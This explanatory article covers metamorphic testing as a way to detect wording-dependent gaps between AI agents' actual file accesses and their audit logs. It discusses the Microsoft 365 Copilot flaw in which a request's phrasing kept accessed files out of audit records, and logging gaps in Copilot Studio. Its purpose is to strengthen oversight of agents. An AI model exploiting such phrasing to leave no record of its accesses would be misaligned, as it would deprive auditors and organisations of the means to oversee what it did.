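# Metamorphic testing for gaps between what AI agents do and what their logs record

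## What is an instruction-dependent gap in an agent's record?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act for a user, for example by opening files, querying databases or sending email. People who oversee agents seldom watch them work and instead read logs afterwards. A log of file accesses is of little use unless it shows what the agent opened regardless of how the user worded the request. A log has an instruction-dependent gap when the frequency of missing or invented entries changes with the wording or format of the request. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, had such a gap until August 2025. Metamorphic testing, which compares several runs of a program with one another and needs no known correct answer, may be a way to find these gaps systematically.

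### A document assistant and its log

As an invented example, an assistant in a small company can read three files: a supplier contract, a budget and a salary list. It consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software around the model. The model only produces text, and the harness does everything else. When an employee asks for a summary of the contract, the harness sends the model the request and a description of one tool, which reads files. The model first outputs a tool call, a short structured text that names the tool and the file. The harness opens the contract, adds its contents to the conversation and runs the model again, and the model writes the summary. At some point in this sequence, the harness also logs an access record, a line with the time, the employee's name, the action "read" and the file "contract". *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness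 by these two jobs, calling tools for the model and recording what happened.

Other parts of the system can also record the same access. The assistant's answer may name the contract or link to it. Most users see only this record, but it is the least reliable, because a model can omit a file it read or cite one it never opened. The file server can log each file it sends, regardless of what the model writes, but the log may identify only the assistant, not the employee it was acting for. The operating system can log that a process opened a file, but that log contains nothing about the conversation, and a customer who rents the assistant as a cloud service usually cannot see it.

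*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies of agent logs, draws a similar distinction. Some logging code sits inside the agent's software, where it has direct access to details such as which step of which task led to a call. Other logging code intercepts traffic at the boundary with a tool, a gateway or the operating system, and needs no changes to the agent. The choice affects how useful the logs are as evidence as well as how convenient they are to collect, because a log can independently check the accounts given by the agent and its harness only if neither of them controls it.

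People use these logs for different purposes. Developers look for the step at which a task went wrong. Security staff may want to know whether an employee went through the customer files just before leaving for a competitor. A company that holds sensitive personal data may need a strict list of everyone who opened it. The logs also matter to lawyers. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* points out that if a record shows that Copilot opened a file on a user's behalf, the other side in a lawsuit can demand that file, even if Copilot only briefly accessed it during a search.

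Access records matter more where permissions are loose, as they often are in large organisations. Copilot gives an employee only material that the employee already has permission to view. But *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that many employees can view far more than anyone intended, through sites open to the whole company and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years. Finding the sensitive files among all the others used to take a person many hours, which deterred most people, but an agent can do it quickly. Where permissions do not stop a read, the log may be the only sign that it happened. Many organisations are in this position. According to Microsoft data that John cites, more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active agents made with low-code or no-code tools.

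### Omissions, fabrications and the gap

Some notation makes the fault precise. Let x be a request, and let A(x) be the set of accesses that the agent makes in a run on x. Each element pairs an action with a file, such as "read, contract". Let L(x) be the set of accesses that the log of that run contains. The two kinds of error are then set differences:

- omissions: A(x) \ L(x), the accesses that took place and are missing from the record;
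- fabrications: L(x) \ A(x), the entries for accesses that did not take place.

The record of a run is accurate when A(x) = L(x). If the agent reads the same file twice and the second read matters, numbering the reads distinguishes them. Four runs of the document assistant, in which every action is a read, illustrate the possible cases.

| Run | Accesses made, A(x) | Accesses recorded, L(x) | Omissions | Fabrications |
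|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | contract | contract | none | none |
| 2 | contract, budget | contract | budget | none |
| 3 | contract | contract, budget | none | budget |
| 4 | contract | salary list | contract | salary list |

Run 4 has one access and one entry, so an auditor who only counted lines would find nothing wrong. Dai and colleagues treat this kind of change as a separate type of error, a rewrite. In set terms, it is both an omission and a fabrication.

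A single run says little about wording, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same request can lead to different accesses on different days, and possibly to different errors in the log. The definition of an instruction-dependent gap therefore concerns frequencies. Write E for the average over many runs on the same request, and vertical bars for the number of elements in a set. The omission rate and the fabrication rate of a request are

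o(x) = E|A(x) \ L(x)| / E|A(x)|

f(x) = E|L(x) \ A(x)| / E|L(x)|

Let x and x′ be two requests that ask for the same work and differ only in wording or format. The log has an instruction-dependent gap if o(x) differs from o(x′), or f(x) from f(x′). The omission rate counts missing entries per access, not per run, so that it doesn't rise just because the assistant opens more files. For example, suppose the logging code loses one entry in twenty at random, and a longer request leads the assistant to open more files. More runs on the longer request will then have a missing entry, even though the wording doesn't affect the logging. The rate per access stays at 5% under both wordings.

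A design error can make the log depend on how a request is phrased, even though ordinary code writes the log. Suppose the document assistant's harness creates the access record by copying file names from the list of references under the finished answer, instead of recording each file as it opens it. For answers in prose, the log is right every time. Then an employee asks for the payment dates as a table. The table layout has no list of references, so the harness has nothing to copy, and L(x) is empty although A(x) contains the contract. The omission is unintentional, and the employee doesn't know that asking for a table caused it. Suppose each request is run 100 times and every run opens one file. If the log omits no entries for the prose request and 60 for the table request, the estimated omission rates are 0 and 0.6.

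Wording can also change what the agent does. If asked for a brief answer, the assistant might read the contract and skip the budget. L(x) then shrinks because A(x) has shrunk, and the record is still accurate. In a common omission, an access is missing from the record under every wording. The log is then badly wrong, but o(x) and o(x′) are equal, so the gap does not depend on the instruction.

### Two measures of a record

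*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how well a log covers what an agent did. Both apply to what the paper calls policy-relevant actions, which include tool calls, file operations, database queries and approvals. Each organisation decides which of them count. The action coverage rate is the fraction of policy-relevant actions that appear in the log at all. Suppose the document assistant reads all three files and then emails a summary, but the log has entries only for the three reads. The action coverage rate is then 3/4, or 0.75.

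Record fidelity is the fraction of necessary fields that the log preserves for each recorded action, averaged over those actions. A field is necessary if an auditor would need it to reconstruct the action's effect. For a file read, the necessary fields might be the file's name, its location, its sensitivity label and the kind of access. If the entry for the contract has all four, and the entries for the budget and the salary list have two each, record fidelity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, about 0.67.

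Either measure can mislead on its own. A log that records four actions only as "a tool ran" has full coverage and almost no fidelity. The reverse error is easier to overlook, because record fidelity ignores actions that have no entry. If the two thin entries in the example are deleted, fidelity rises from 0.67 to 1, while coverage falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Nian and colleagues also assign a value of 1 on both measures to a run with no relevant actions, on the ground that nothing is missing. This can distort comparisons between wordings, because one that makes the assistant refuse the task will score 1 on both measures.

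Neither measure detects fabrications, because both start from actions that occurred. If every access counts as relevant, the action coverage rate of a run is |A(x) ∩ L(x)| / |A(x)|, and run 3 in the table above scores 1 despite its invented entry for the budget. A natural counterpart is |A(x) ∩ L(x)| / |L(x)|, the share of log entries that record a real access. Run 3 scores 1/2 on this measure.

### The Copilot audit-log incident

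Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from a company's own files, email and meetings. According to Microsoft's documentation, each exchange produces an audit record, which administrators can search in the company's compliance portal. The record's AccessedResources field is supposed to hold references to all the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed in response to the request. In the notation above, Microsoft promises that L(x) contains every element of A(x).

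On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training firm Pistachio, noticed that Copilot's audit entries were unreliable. He was triggering them to test a feature his company was developing, as he recounts in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Through further trials, he found that how the user asked Copilot to present its answer affected whether the file appeared in the audit record. This could happen with any file, whether or not the user had already opened it through Copilot, and even when the user had no wish to hide anything.

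Descriptions of the faulty record differ slightly. Korman calls the audit log "empty", heise's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. The last two imply that the conversation was recorded with a blank list of files. On the measures of Nian and colleagues, such a record has complete coverage but poor fidelity if the conversation counts as the action, and zero coverage if the file access does. Counting the file access is more useful, because someone who searches the log for the contract will find nothing. Everything in the published accounts points to omission, although heise accused Copilot in its headline of having "falsified" logs, which suggests fabrication.

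When Copilot reads a file for a user, Korman explains, the audit log records only the Copilot interaction, not the file-access event that would appear if the user had opened the file directly. He thinks this is the right design, since the user did not open the file, but it meant that the log had nothing else an auditor could use in place of the missing entry.

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft at once. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, though Microsoft's tracking page still listed his report as "reproducing". On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix was due on 17 August and that he could publish the day after. He asked about a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to refer to the same flaw. Microsoft first replied that it gives CVE numbers only when customers have to act. That was not its policy, since *Toward greater transparency* (2024) commits Microsoft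 to CVE numbers for critical flaws in cloud services whether or not customers need to do anything. Microsoft then explained that it had rated this flaw "important", one level below "critical". Korman concedes that the second answer fits the policy, but he disagrees with the policy. The flaw got no number, and in a call on 14 August Microsoft told him that it had no plans to inform customers either.

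The flaw was also older than his report. According to heise, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, had described it in August 2024 at Black Hat, a large security conference. Companies that used Copilot in the intervening year may have incomplete logs from that time, and the fix does not let them tell which entries are missing.

Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from Korman. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* lists his post as its only report and qualifies its summary with "reportedly" and "allegedly". But Bargury's earlier disclosure supports him, and the flaw almost certainly existed, since Microsoft rated and repaired it. The flaw's consequences are harder to judge. The OECD's incident entry, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), notes that nobody has reported direct harm, but this is weak reassurance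 because the evidence of any misuse would have been in the log entries that Copilot failed to write.

Microsoft appears never to have published the cause. Korman's post describes only the behaviour, and he says he would have preferred Microsoft to disclose the problem so that customers could have the details. The audit record may have depended on some feature of the finished answer, as in the invented assistant with its list of references, or the reason may have been quite different. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell which other phrasings might have had the same effect, or whether Microsoft fixed the underlying error or only the phrasings it knew about.

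On 22 August 2025, Tony Redmond, who writes for Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, independently checked the repair by giving Copilot a request of the kind that had caused the trouble and then looking up the audit record. The record contained details of the files Copilot had reviewed, as it should. He also examined a separate set of compliance records, which Microsoft keeps in the user's mailbox. These now listed the files consulted, apparently a recent change. His published test covers one request in one organisation, so it provides good evidence that the known fault had gone but very little evidence about other wordings.

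Two other gaps in Microsoft's logs were simpler. Until March 2024, the AccessedResources field was blank for every question that a user asked Copilot about a meeting, according to Microsoft's notice to administrators, *AccessedResources field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions*. Anyone who opened one of these records could have seen the omission. The other gap affected records of administrators' actions, not an agent's. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes how the company's researchers changed the settings of a test agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and waited a day for the log to update. Four types of action left no entry, although Microsoft documents them as logged. They included removing an agent's authentication, which opens it to anonymous users, and switching off one of its logs. Datadog confirmed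 that Microsoft had repaired the logging by October 2025, but in November two of the four types were again failing to appear reliably. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said that they could not reproduce the problem, but a successful retest shows only that the logging worked on the day of the test.

Datadog's procedure was to perform each action mentioned in the documentation and look for its entry in the log. Copilot's file records would most likely have passed the same test in June 2025, because a tester would have asked for a summary of a document in the usual way and found the document in the audit record. The fault appeared only with requests that an ordinary test had no reason to include, and Korman found it by accident while working on something else. The incident leaves open how anyone could find such a gap on purpose, when a user can phrase one request in countless ways and nobody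 has a correct record to compare with the log.

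## What is metamorphic testing, and why does it need no correct answer?

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when nobody knows the right output in advance. The tester runs a program at least twice, on inputs that are related in a known way, and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. For example, suppose a route finder gives 34 km as the shortest distance from one town to another, and 41 km for the return trip. If all the roads are two-way, the distances should be equal, so the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true distance.

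### The oracle problem

A test is only useful if the tester can tell a right output from a wrong one. Software engineers call any means of doing this a test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. The oracle for a payroll program might be a set of payslips that an accountant has worked out by hand. The oracle problem is that for many programs, no oracle exists or using one is impractical. In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called such programs non-testable. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, quotes her description of programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". A simulation of next week's weather is an example, because a forecaster who already knew the weather would have no reason to run it.

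The 2015 survey by Barr and colleagues covers 694 publications and sorts oracles by where they come from. A specified oracle is a formal statement of what the program should do. Microsoft's promise of complete audit records comes close to one for Copilot, but nobody can check whether a record is complete without knowing what Copilot accessed. An implicit oracle relies on the general knowledge that some behaviour, such as a crash, is almost always a fault. This would not have helped with Copilot either, because an audit record that lists no files is correct whenever the user's question needed no files.

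A human oracle is a person who inspects the output. Tony Redmond acted as one when he checked Microsoft's repair of Copilot. A derived oracle comes from other evidence about the program, such as its manual, an earlier version or its behaviour in other runs. Barr and colleagues put metamorphic testing in this group.

Access records have the oracle problem because requests to agents are open-ended. Suppose an employee asks the document assistant from the earlier example whether the company can afford to renew its supplier contract. The assistant might open the contract and the budget. It might find the price in the budget and never open the contract, or it might also open the salary list, because wages come out of the same money. All three runs could produce a good answer, and the same request could lead to a different run tomorrow. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large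 Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents' plans in general, which often have several acceptable forms. So nobody can write down the correct log, L(x), before the run. After the run, the correct log is A(x), the accesses the agent made, but many customers of cloud services have no independent record of these.

### Relations between runs

Let f be the function that a program is meant to compute, with inputs from a set X and outputs in a set Y. A metamorphic relation is a property that f must have across several inputs and their outputs. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, define it as a set

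R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n ≥ 2,

and a group of n inputs and their n outputs satisfies the relation if it belongs to R. The tester chooses some of the inputs, the source inputs, and constructs the others, the follow-up inputs, from them. In the simplest case there is one of each, and the relation has the form

if R_in(x, x′), then R_out(f(x), f(x′)).

R_in describes how to get the follow-up input x′ from the source input x, and R_out describes how the two outputs must compare. A metamorphic relation therefore connects different runs, whereas an ordinary assertion in a program, such as "the total is never negative", has to hold in every run.

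Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, illustrate this with the sine function. Few people could say whether −0.5365 is the right value of sin(12), but a rule of trigonometry states that sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x. To see the rule catch a fault, take a program P that calculates sines by adding up the terms of the series x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 and so on. The programmer has made a mistake, and P stops after the third term. The test has four steps:

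1. Choose a source input, for example x = 1.
2. Transform it into the follow-up input, π − 1, which is about 2.1416.
3. Run the program on both inputs. P(1) is 0.8417 and P(2.1416) is 0.8800.
4. Check the relation. The outputs should be equal apart from rounding, but they differ by about 0.038, so P is faulty.

The true value for both inputs is 0.8415, but the tester did not need to know that to find the error. The output for x = 1 is so close to the true value that most people would have accepted it. The violation shows that at least one output is wrong, but not which one, and here both are. Steps 1 to 4 are also easy to automate, because a computer can pick thousands of source inputs at random and use the same relation to check them all.

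For the document assistant, the source request could ask for the contract's payment dates in a sentence, and the follow-up could ask for them in a table. The relation would require both logs to list the same files. With the earlier harness that logs only the references under an answer, the first log would list the contract and the second would be empty.

One pair of runs proves little, because an agent's accesses vary from run to run. Software testers had the same problem long before agents, with programs that use random numbers. Barr and colleagues describe a solution by Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer called statistical metamorphic testing. It checks the relation by applying a statistical test to the outputs, instead of requiring two outputs to be equal.

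### Why a wrong program can pass

A metamorphic relation is a condition that every correct program must satisfy, though a wrong program may satisfy it too. Every correct sine program satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x), but so does a program that always returns zero. Adding relations can catch more wrong programs, because different wrong programs violate different relations. The table compares five attempts at a sine program on three relations.

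| What the program computes | f(π − x) = f(x) | f(−x) = −f(x) | f(x)² + f(π/2 − x)² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 | violated | satisfied | violated |
| 2 sin(x) | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| cos(x) | violated | violated | satisfied |
| the sine without its minus sign, \|sin(x)\| | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| the sine with the wrong sign, −sin(x) | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

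Each of the first four programs violates at least one relation. The last program gives the wrong answer for almost every input but still passes all three tests, no matter how many source inputs the tester tries. Checking it against a single known value would expose the error, since the sine of π/2 is 1 and this program returns −1.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, and sound if all the behaviour it accepts is correct. A valid metamorphic relation is complete but usually not sound. If the document assistant's log never recorded anything, it would still pass, like the program that always returns zero, because the log would be equally empty for the sentence and for the table.

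Completeness depends on the relation being valid for every input the tester uses it on, and testers can easily get this wrong. In *Bug or not Bug?*, Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023) tested a small calculator with the relation that multiplying both inputs by a constant greater than one should increase the result. On random pairs of digits, addition violated the relation in 1% of cases, even though the calculator was correct. Both digits in those cases were zero, so multiplying them did not increase their sum.

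False alarms are much more common when the inputs are sentences, because a small rewording can change their meaning. Terragni (2026) reports in *From Untestable to Testable* that his group manually examined 937 violations from tests of language models and judged about 62% to be real faults.

### From binary search to language models

Programmers used identities such as the one for the sine well before 1998. Segura and colleagues mention work by Manuel Blum and others, who split an input into parts and checked whether numerical programs gave consistent results. Paul Ammann and John Knight proposed in 1988 that when a program's output is clearly wrong, the program should run again on the same input in another form, such as π − x instead of x. They wanted to keep a faulty program working, and their technique allowed only equalities.

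Chen, Cheung and Yiu named the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) and proposed it as a way to choose new test cases. They observed that testers usually learn nothing more from a test once a program has passed it. They suggested assuming that the program still contains an error and using the passed test to find a related input that would reveal it.

One of their examples is binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly discarding the half that cannot contain it. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly finds 25 in sixth place, but its code contains an error. After comparing 25 with the middle number, 15, the program should continue with 18, 25 and 40, but it skips the 18. The follow-up tests search for 25's neighbours, 18 and 40. The program should find them in fifth and seventh place, but it fails on both.

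In that example a tester can read the right positions off the list. The shortest path through a large network is harder to check, because confirming that no shorter path exists can take as much work as finding the path. Chen and colleagues gave an example of a program that wrongly replaces the distance to a point with the latest one it has calculated, instead of keeping the smaller of the two. In a small network, the program reported a shortest path of length 34 from point c to point a, by way of d and b. Asking for the path from a to c exposed the error, since the length should have been the same. So did asking separately for the paths from c to b and from b to a, whose lengths should have added up to 34.

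The method spread slowly at first. Segura and colleagues found 119 papers on it from 1998 to November 2015, 86 of them from 2009 or later. By 2015, researchers had applied it in more than 12 areas, including web services and computer graphics, often using relations that were not equations. For example, adding a word to a search engine query should not increase the number of results. Segura and colleagues tried this on Google, which reported about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", which satisfies the relation.

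*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), a survey published two decades after the first report, described the method as a way both to generate tests and to check their results. *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls it a mainstream technique for the oracle problem. Fu and colleagues say it is now part of an international standard for software testing, and Terragni lists Meta, NASA and Google among the organisations that have used it.

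The 2026 survey by Zheng and colleagues reviews 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models, most of them published after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some use the method to test language models, including models that act as agents. Others use language models to think of relations, transform the inputs and write the code that runs the tests, which is the work that has always made the method laborious.

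### Compilers and databases

Some of the method's best results concern compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a computer. A compiler can make a mistake without warning, producing a program that runs normally but does the wrong thing. Vu Le, Mehrdad Afshari and Zhendong Su presented a test for this in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014). They ran a program on a particular input, noted which lines of code never ran, and deleted some of those lines at random. On that input, the shortened program must behave exactly like the original. They then compiled both versions with the same compiler and compared the outputs.

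A compiler must produce code that works for every input, so it cannot treat the deleted lines as useless. It may therefore rearrange and simplify the two versions in different ways, and an error in one of those steps can make their outputs differ. In eleven months of testing, Le and colleagues found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. In most cases the compiler had produced wrong code without warning. Developers had fixed more than 100 of the bugs by the time the paper appeared.

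Databases can also return a wrong answer without an error message. Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su's *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2020) uses the fact that a condition in a database query can be true, false or unknown. "Salary above 50,000" is true for some employees, false for others and unknown where the salary field is blank. The source query asks for all employees, and three follow-up queries each ask for the employees with one of these results. Together, the three answers must contain the same employees as the answer to the source query. Rigger and Su found 175 bugs in systems that include MySQL, SQLite and CockroachDB, and 77 of them produced wrong results without a crash or an error message. Developers had fixed 125 of the bugs by publication.

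A missing access record is a similar fault, since the agent finishes its task normally and nothing alerts the user or the auditor. In the compiler and database tests, deleting code that never runs was certain to leave the output unchanged, and the three conditions were certain to cover every row. Tests of agents lack that certainty, because nobody can prove that two English sentences ask an agent for exactly the same work.

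### Comparing two programs instead of two runs

Differential testing also needs no correct answer. The tester gives the same input to two programs that should do the same job and checks whether their outputs differ. Barr and colleagues describe the idea under an older name, the pseudo-oracle, which Weyuker and Martin Davis introduced for non-testable programs. Differential testing checks whether f₁(x) = f₂(x) for two programs, while metamorphic testing compares f(x) with f(x′) for one program.

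The two methods miss different faults. The sine program with the wrong sign passes all three metamorphic tests in the table, but comparing it with any established mathematics library would expose the error. But differential testing requires a second program, and it misses any mistake that both programs share. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which showed that separately written versions of a program cannot be relied on to fail independently.

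Two companies' AI assistants may open different files for the same request, and both logs may be right. It makes more sense to use the file server as the second program and compare its log with the assistant's log of the same run, because both should describe the same accesses. This would reveal even an omission that occurs under every wording of the request, but it requires a server log that identifies the run.

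### How many relations replace an oracle?

A tester with no oracle and no second program has to rely on relations, and Liu and colleagues measured how well relations substitute for an oracle. They used five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines that solve textbook problems, such as multiplying sparse matrices and packing items into several knapsacks. Between 9 and 13 university students worked on each program. The students had no practical testing experience and received three hours of training. Working alone, each then had 90 minutes per program to write down as many relations as they could. After the trainers removed the few invalid relations, 99 remained, between 16 and 27 for each program.

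Before the main experiment began, two of the five programs, both taken from published code, violated some of the relations. Liu and colleagues traced the violations to three real errors and corrected them. They then made 4,733 faulty copies of the five programs, each with one small artificial change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign.

They compared three ways of finding the faulty copies, with up to 1,000 test inputs for each. Without an oracle, a tester notices only the copies that crash. With an oracle, for which the corrected program served, the tester also notices every wrong output. Metamorphic testing should fall somewhere in between, and Liu and colleagues expressed its position as

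M = (n_relations − n_crashes) / (n_oracle − n_crashes),

where each n is the number of faulty copies that the method found. If crashes revealed 100 copies, the oracle 500 and the relations 460, M would be 360/400, or 0.9.

M varied widely between single relations. Of the 99, 55 reached at least 0.5 on their own, and 19 reached 0.9. When all the relations for a program were used together, M was between 0.96 and 1.18. It can exceed 1 because the follow-up inputs were not among the oracle's 1,000 inputs and sometimes triggered faults that those 1,000 had missed. Far fewer relations were usually enough to reach 0.9. When they were picked arbitrarily from the full set, it took between three and six on average, depending on the program.

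Liu and colleagues conclude that three to six "diverse" relations can match an oracle. This goes slightly further than their data, because those numbers came from arbitrary selections. They tested diversity separately by having four experienced assessors sort each program's relations into groups of similar ones, then comparing selections from different groups with random selections of the same size. Overall, the diverse selections found more faults and gave more consistent results, but for two of the five programs, the average number of faults found did not differ significantly once the four assessors' results were combined. Diversity is still sensible advice. In the sine table, for example, a tester who added f(x + 2π) = f(x) to f(π − x) = f(x) would still miss the doubled sine, while the relation with the squares would catch it.

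The study's numbers apply to small programs with clear specifications, whose purpose the students already understood. Its oracle was a corrected copy of each program, so a fault that both the relations and the oracle missed would not have lowered the score of either. A customer who tests an agent's log usually has neither a specification of how the harness writes the log nor a corrected copy to compare it with. Three to six rewordings of a request may therefore be far too few.

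## Has the method found faults in other tools that report what a program did?

The programs in Liu and colleagues' experiment calculated answers, whereas an agent's log describes what another piece of software did. Programmers have long used two other kinds of tool that do this, code coverage profilers and debuggers. A code coverage profiler reports which lines of a program ran during a test, and how many times. A debugger lets a programmer pause a running program, see which line it has reached and inspect its data. Neither has a ready oracle, but researchers have found faults in both by comparing runs, including cases where the tool reported that a line had not run when it had.

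### Profilers and their errors

Most of this research concerns gcov and llvm-cov, the profilers that come with the GCC and LLVM compilers. The compiler adds counters to a program, the program runs, and the profiler prints the source code with execution counts beside the lines. A count of zero means the line did not run. Some lines have no count because the compiler put no counter there. Checking a profile directly requires working out how many times every line should run, which is impractical for all but the smallest programs.

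*Hunting for Bugs in Code Coverage Tools via Randomized Differential Testing* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) sorts coverage tools' errors into three types. In a missing marking, a line ran but its count is zero. In a spurious marking, a line has a positive count but never ran. In a wrong frequency, a line ran, but not as often as its count indicates. Missing and spurious markings correspond to omissions and fabrications in an agent's log. A wrong frequency is like a log with two entries for a file that the agent read once.

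An error in a profile can also make other tools give wrong results. Le and colleagues' compiler test deletes lines that did not run, so it depends on a profiler to identify those lines correctly. In an example from Yang and Zhou's paper, a short program calculates a value and prints it. The calculation ran, but llvm-cov gave it a count of zero. If the compiler test deletes that line, the program prints 0 instead of 1, and the tester wrongly blames the compiler.

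### Checking a profiler against itself

Cod is a tool that applies metamorphic testing to profilers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Self-Validation for Code Coverage Profilers*, based it on the same kind of deletion, but with the profiler as the program under test. Write C_P(s) for the count that the profiler gives line s of program P. Cod takes some lines with a count of zero and deletes them, which produces a shorter program P′. It then runs P′ on the same input and checks that

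C_P(s) = C_P′(s) for every line s that is in both programs.

Suppose a shop's program adds up an order and prints a warning if the total is negative. For an ordinary order, the profiler reports that the adding line ran three times and the warning line never ran. Cod deletes the warning line and runs the program again, and now the profiler reports that the adding line ran four times. If the warning line never ran, the program did the same work both times, so one of the two counts must be wrong. If it did run, deleting it changed what the program did, and the profiler was wrong to report that it never ran.

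In four months of testing, Cod found 196 potential bugs, 123 in gcov and 73 in llvm-cov. Developers confirmed 23 of them, and only those are firmly established. The other 173 are not necessarily false alarms, because several test programs can expose the same bug and developers do not investigate every report. *DEBCOVDIFF* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same two profilers, credits Cod with producing no false positives.

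C2V, the tool from Yang and Zhou's paper, uses differential testing instead. It generates random C programs, runs each one through both gcov and llvm-cov, and looks for lines where their counts differ. It found 46 bugs in gcov and 37 in llvm-cov, of which developers confirmed or fixed 42 and 28, respectively. The code often shows which profiler is wrong, though the disagreement alone does not. In one case, llvm-cov reported that two return statements had both run in a single call of a function, which is impossible because the first one to run ends the call. The function's return value showed which count was wrong.

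C2V found 70 faults and Cod found 23, but these totals are weak evidence about which method is better. C2V came first, and hardly anyone had tested these profilers systematically before, so it probably had more easy faults to find. C2V can compare only lines for which both profilers give a count, which was about half of the lines in the test programs. It cannot work at all for languages with only one established profiler.

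### A line that ran and a count of zero

Neither Cod nor C2V can find LLVM bug 45166. The 15-line program that exposes it makes an unusual jump. Line 10 saves the program's current position and tests whether the program has just jumped back to it. The first time, the test fails, so the program continues to line 13, which fills a small array. Line 14 then calls the function on line 7, which jumps back to line 10. This time the test succeeds, and line 11 ends the program.

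| Line | What it does | llvm-cov | llvm-cov after deletion of line 13 | gcov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | jumps back to line 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | saves the position and tests for a jump | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | ends the program | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | fills an array | 0 | deleted | no count |
| 14 | calls the function on line 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The program cannot reach line 14 without passing line 13, so the zero in llvm-cov's report is wrong. Zhang and colleagues explain that llvm-cov calculates some counts from others instead of keeping a counter for every part of a program, which probably caused the error. The main function started once and ended at line 11 once, so subtraction would give 1 − 1 = 0 runs for the code after line 11. That result is wrong because the program passed line 13 before it jumped back and ended at line 11.

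Cod finds nothing wrong because it deletes line 13 and no other line uses the array, so all the remaining counts stay the same. The relation covers only lines in both versions, so it tests the zero indirectly, through the deletion's effect on other lines. If line 14 had used the array to decide how often to repeat something, the deletion could have changed a count and exposed the error. C2V also finds nothing, because gcov gives no count for line 13 to compare with the zero.

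A debugger can show in a few seconds whether line 13 ran. The programmer sets a breakpoint, an instruction to pause at that line, and starts the program. In LLDB, LLVM's debugger, the program pauses at line 13, so the line ran. The original report to LLVM's developers, *wrong coverage for struct pointer array assignment*, uses the same check.

Zhang and colleagues attribute similar errors to functions that never return to the code that called them, a limitation LLVM's documentation has acknowledged since 2016. A February 2026 report to LLVM describes another such fault, in which llvm-cov marks unreachable code as executed when a function ends the whole program.

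### Checking a profiler against a debugger

In *Heterogeneous Testing for Coverage Profilers Empowered with Debugging Support* (2023), Yang, Sun and colleagues present Decov, which automates the comparison between a profiler and a debugger. They call the debugger a heterogeneous source because it obtains its information in a different way from a profiler. Decov runs a program once with the profiler and twice in the debugger, once with a breakpoint on every line and once stepping through a line at a time. It then compares the profiler's count for each line with the number of times the debugger stopped there.

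Debuggers and profilers count differently, so Decov needs rules to avoid reporting differences in convention as faults. When moving line by line, a debugger stops twice at a line that calls a function, once before the call and once after it. With breakpoints, it stops only once at a loop, however often the loop repeats. Decov therefore uses the breakpoint run for function calls and the line-by-line run for loops. For most other lines, it accepts a profiler count that matches either run. It also filters out several known kinds of harmless disagreement.

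Decov led to 21 bug reports. Developers confirmed 19, and the other two were duplicates. The developers had fixed five bugs by publication. Two of the gcov bugs were present in a version from March 2012, about eight years before Decov found them.

One of the fixed bugs was a fabrication. The program sets a variable to 32 and returns 1 only if the variable is less than 8. The debugger never reached the return statement, but llvm-cov reported that it had run once. Cod builds its follow-up input by deleting lines that have a count of zero in the record it is testing. In this program llvm-cov gave no line a count of zero, so Cod had nothing to delete and could not run its test. An error in the record can therefore prevent Cod from testing that record.

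Yang and Sun's team reran Cod and C2V on the programs behind the 19 confirmed bugs. Cod detected none of them, and C2V detected 12. This comparison favours Decov, because the team had reported only new bugs, which excluded most of what Cod and C2V had found. A fairer comparison used older versions of the profilers, from before developers had fixed many of the bugs from the earlier studies. Decov flagged 217 programs for gcov, but 190 of them satisfied Cod's relation, so only 27 were among the 268 that Cod flagged. These are potential bugs, and many may have the same cause, but each method exposes faults that the other misses.

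Decov also detected 21 of Cod's 23 bugs and 39 of the 53 C2V bugs the team tried it on. It missed the rest, so even a second source of a different kind did not replace the other two methods. Decov was slower than Cod, averaging 2 to 2.6 seconds per program compared with 0.3 to 0.4.

### Debuggers can be wrong too

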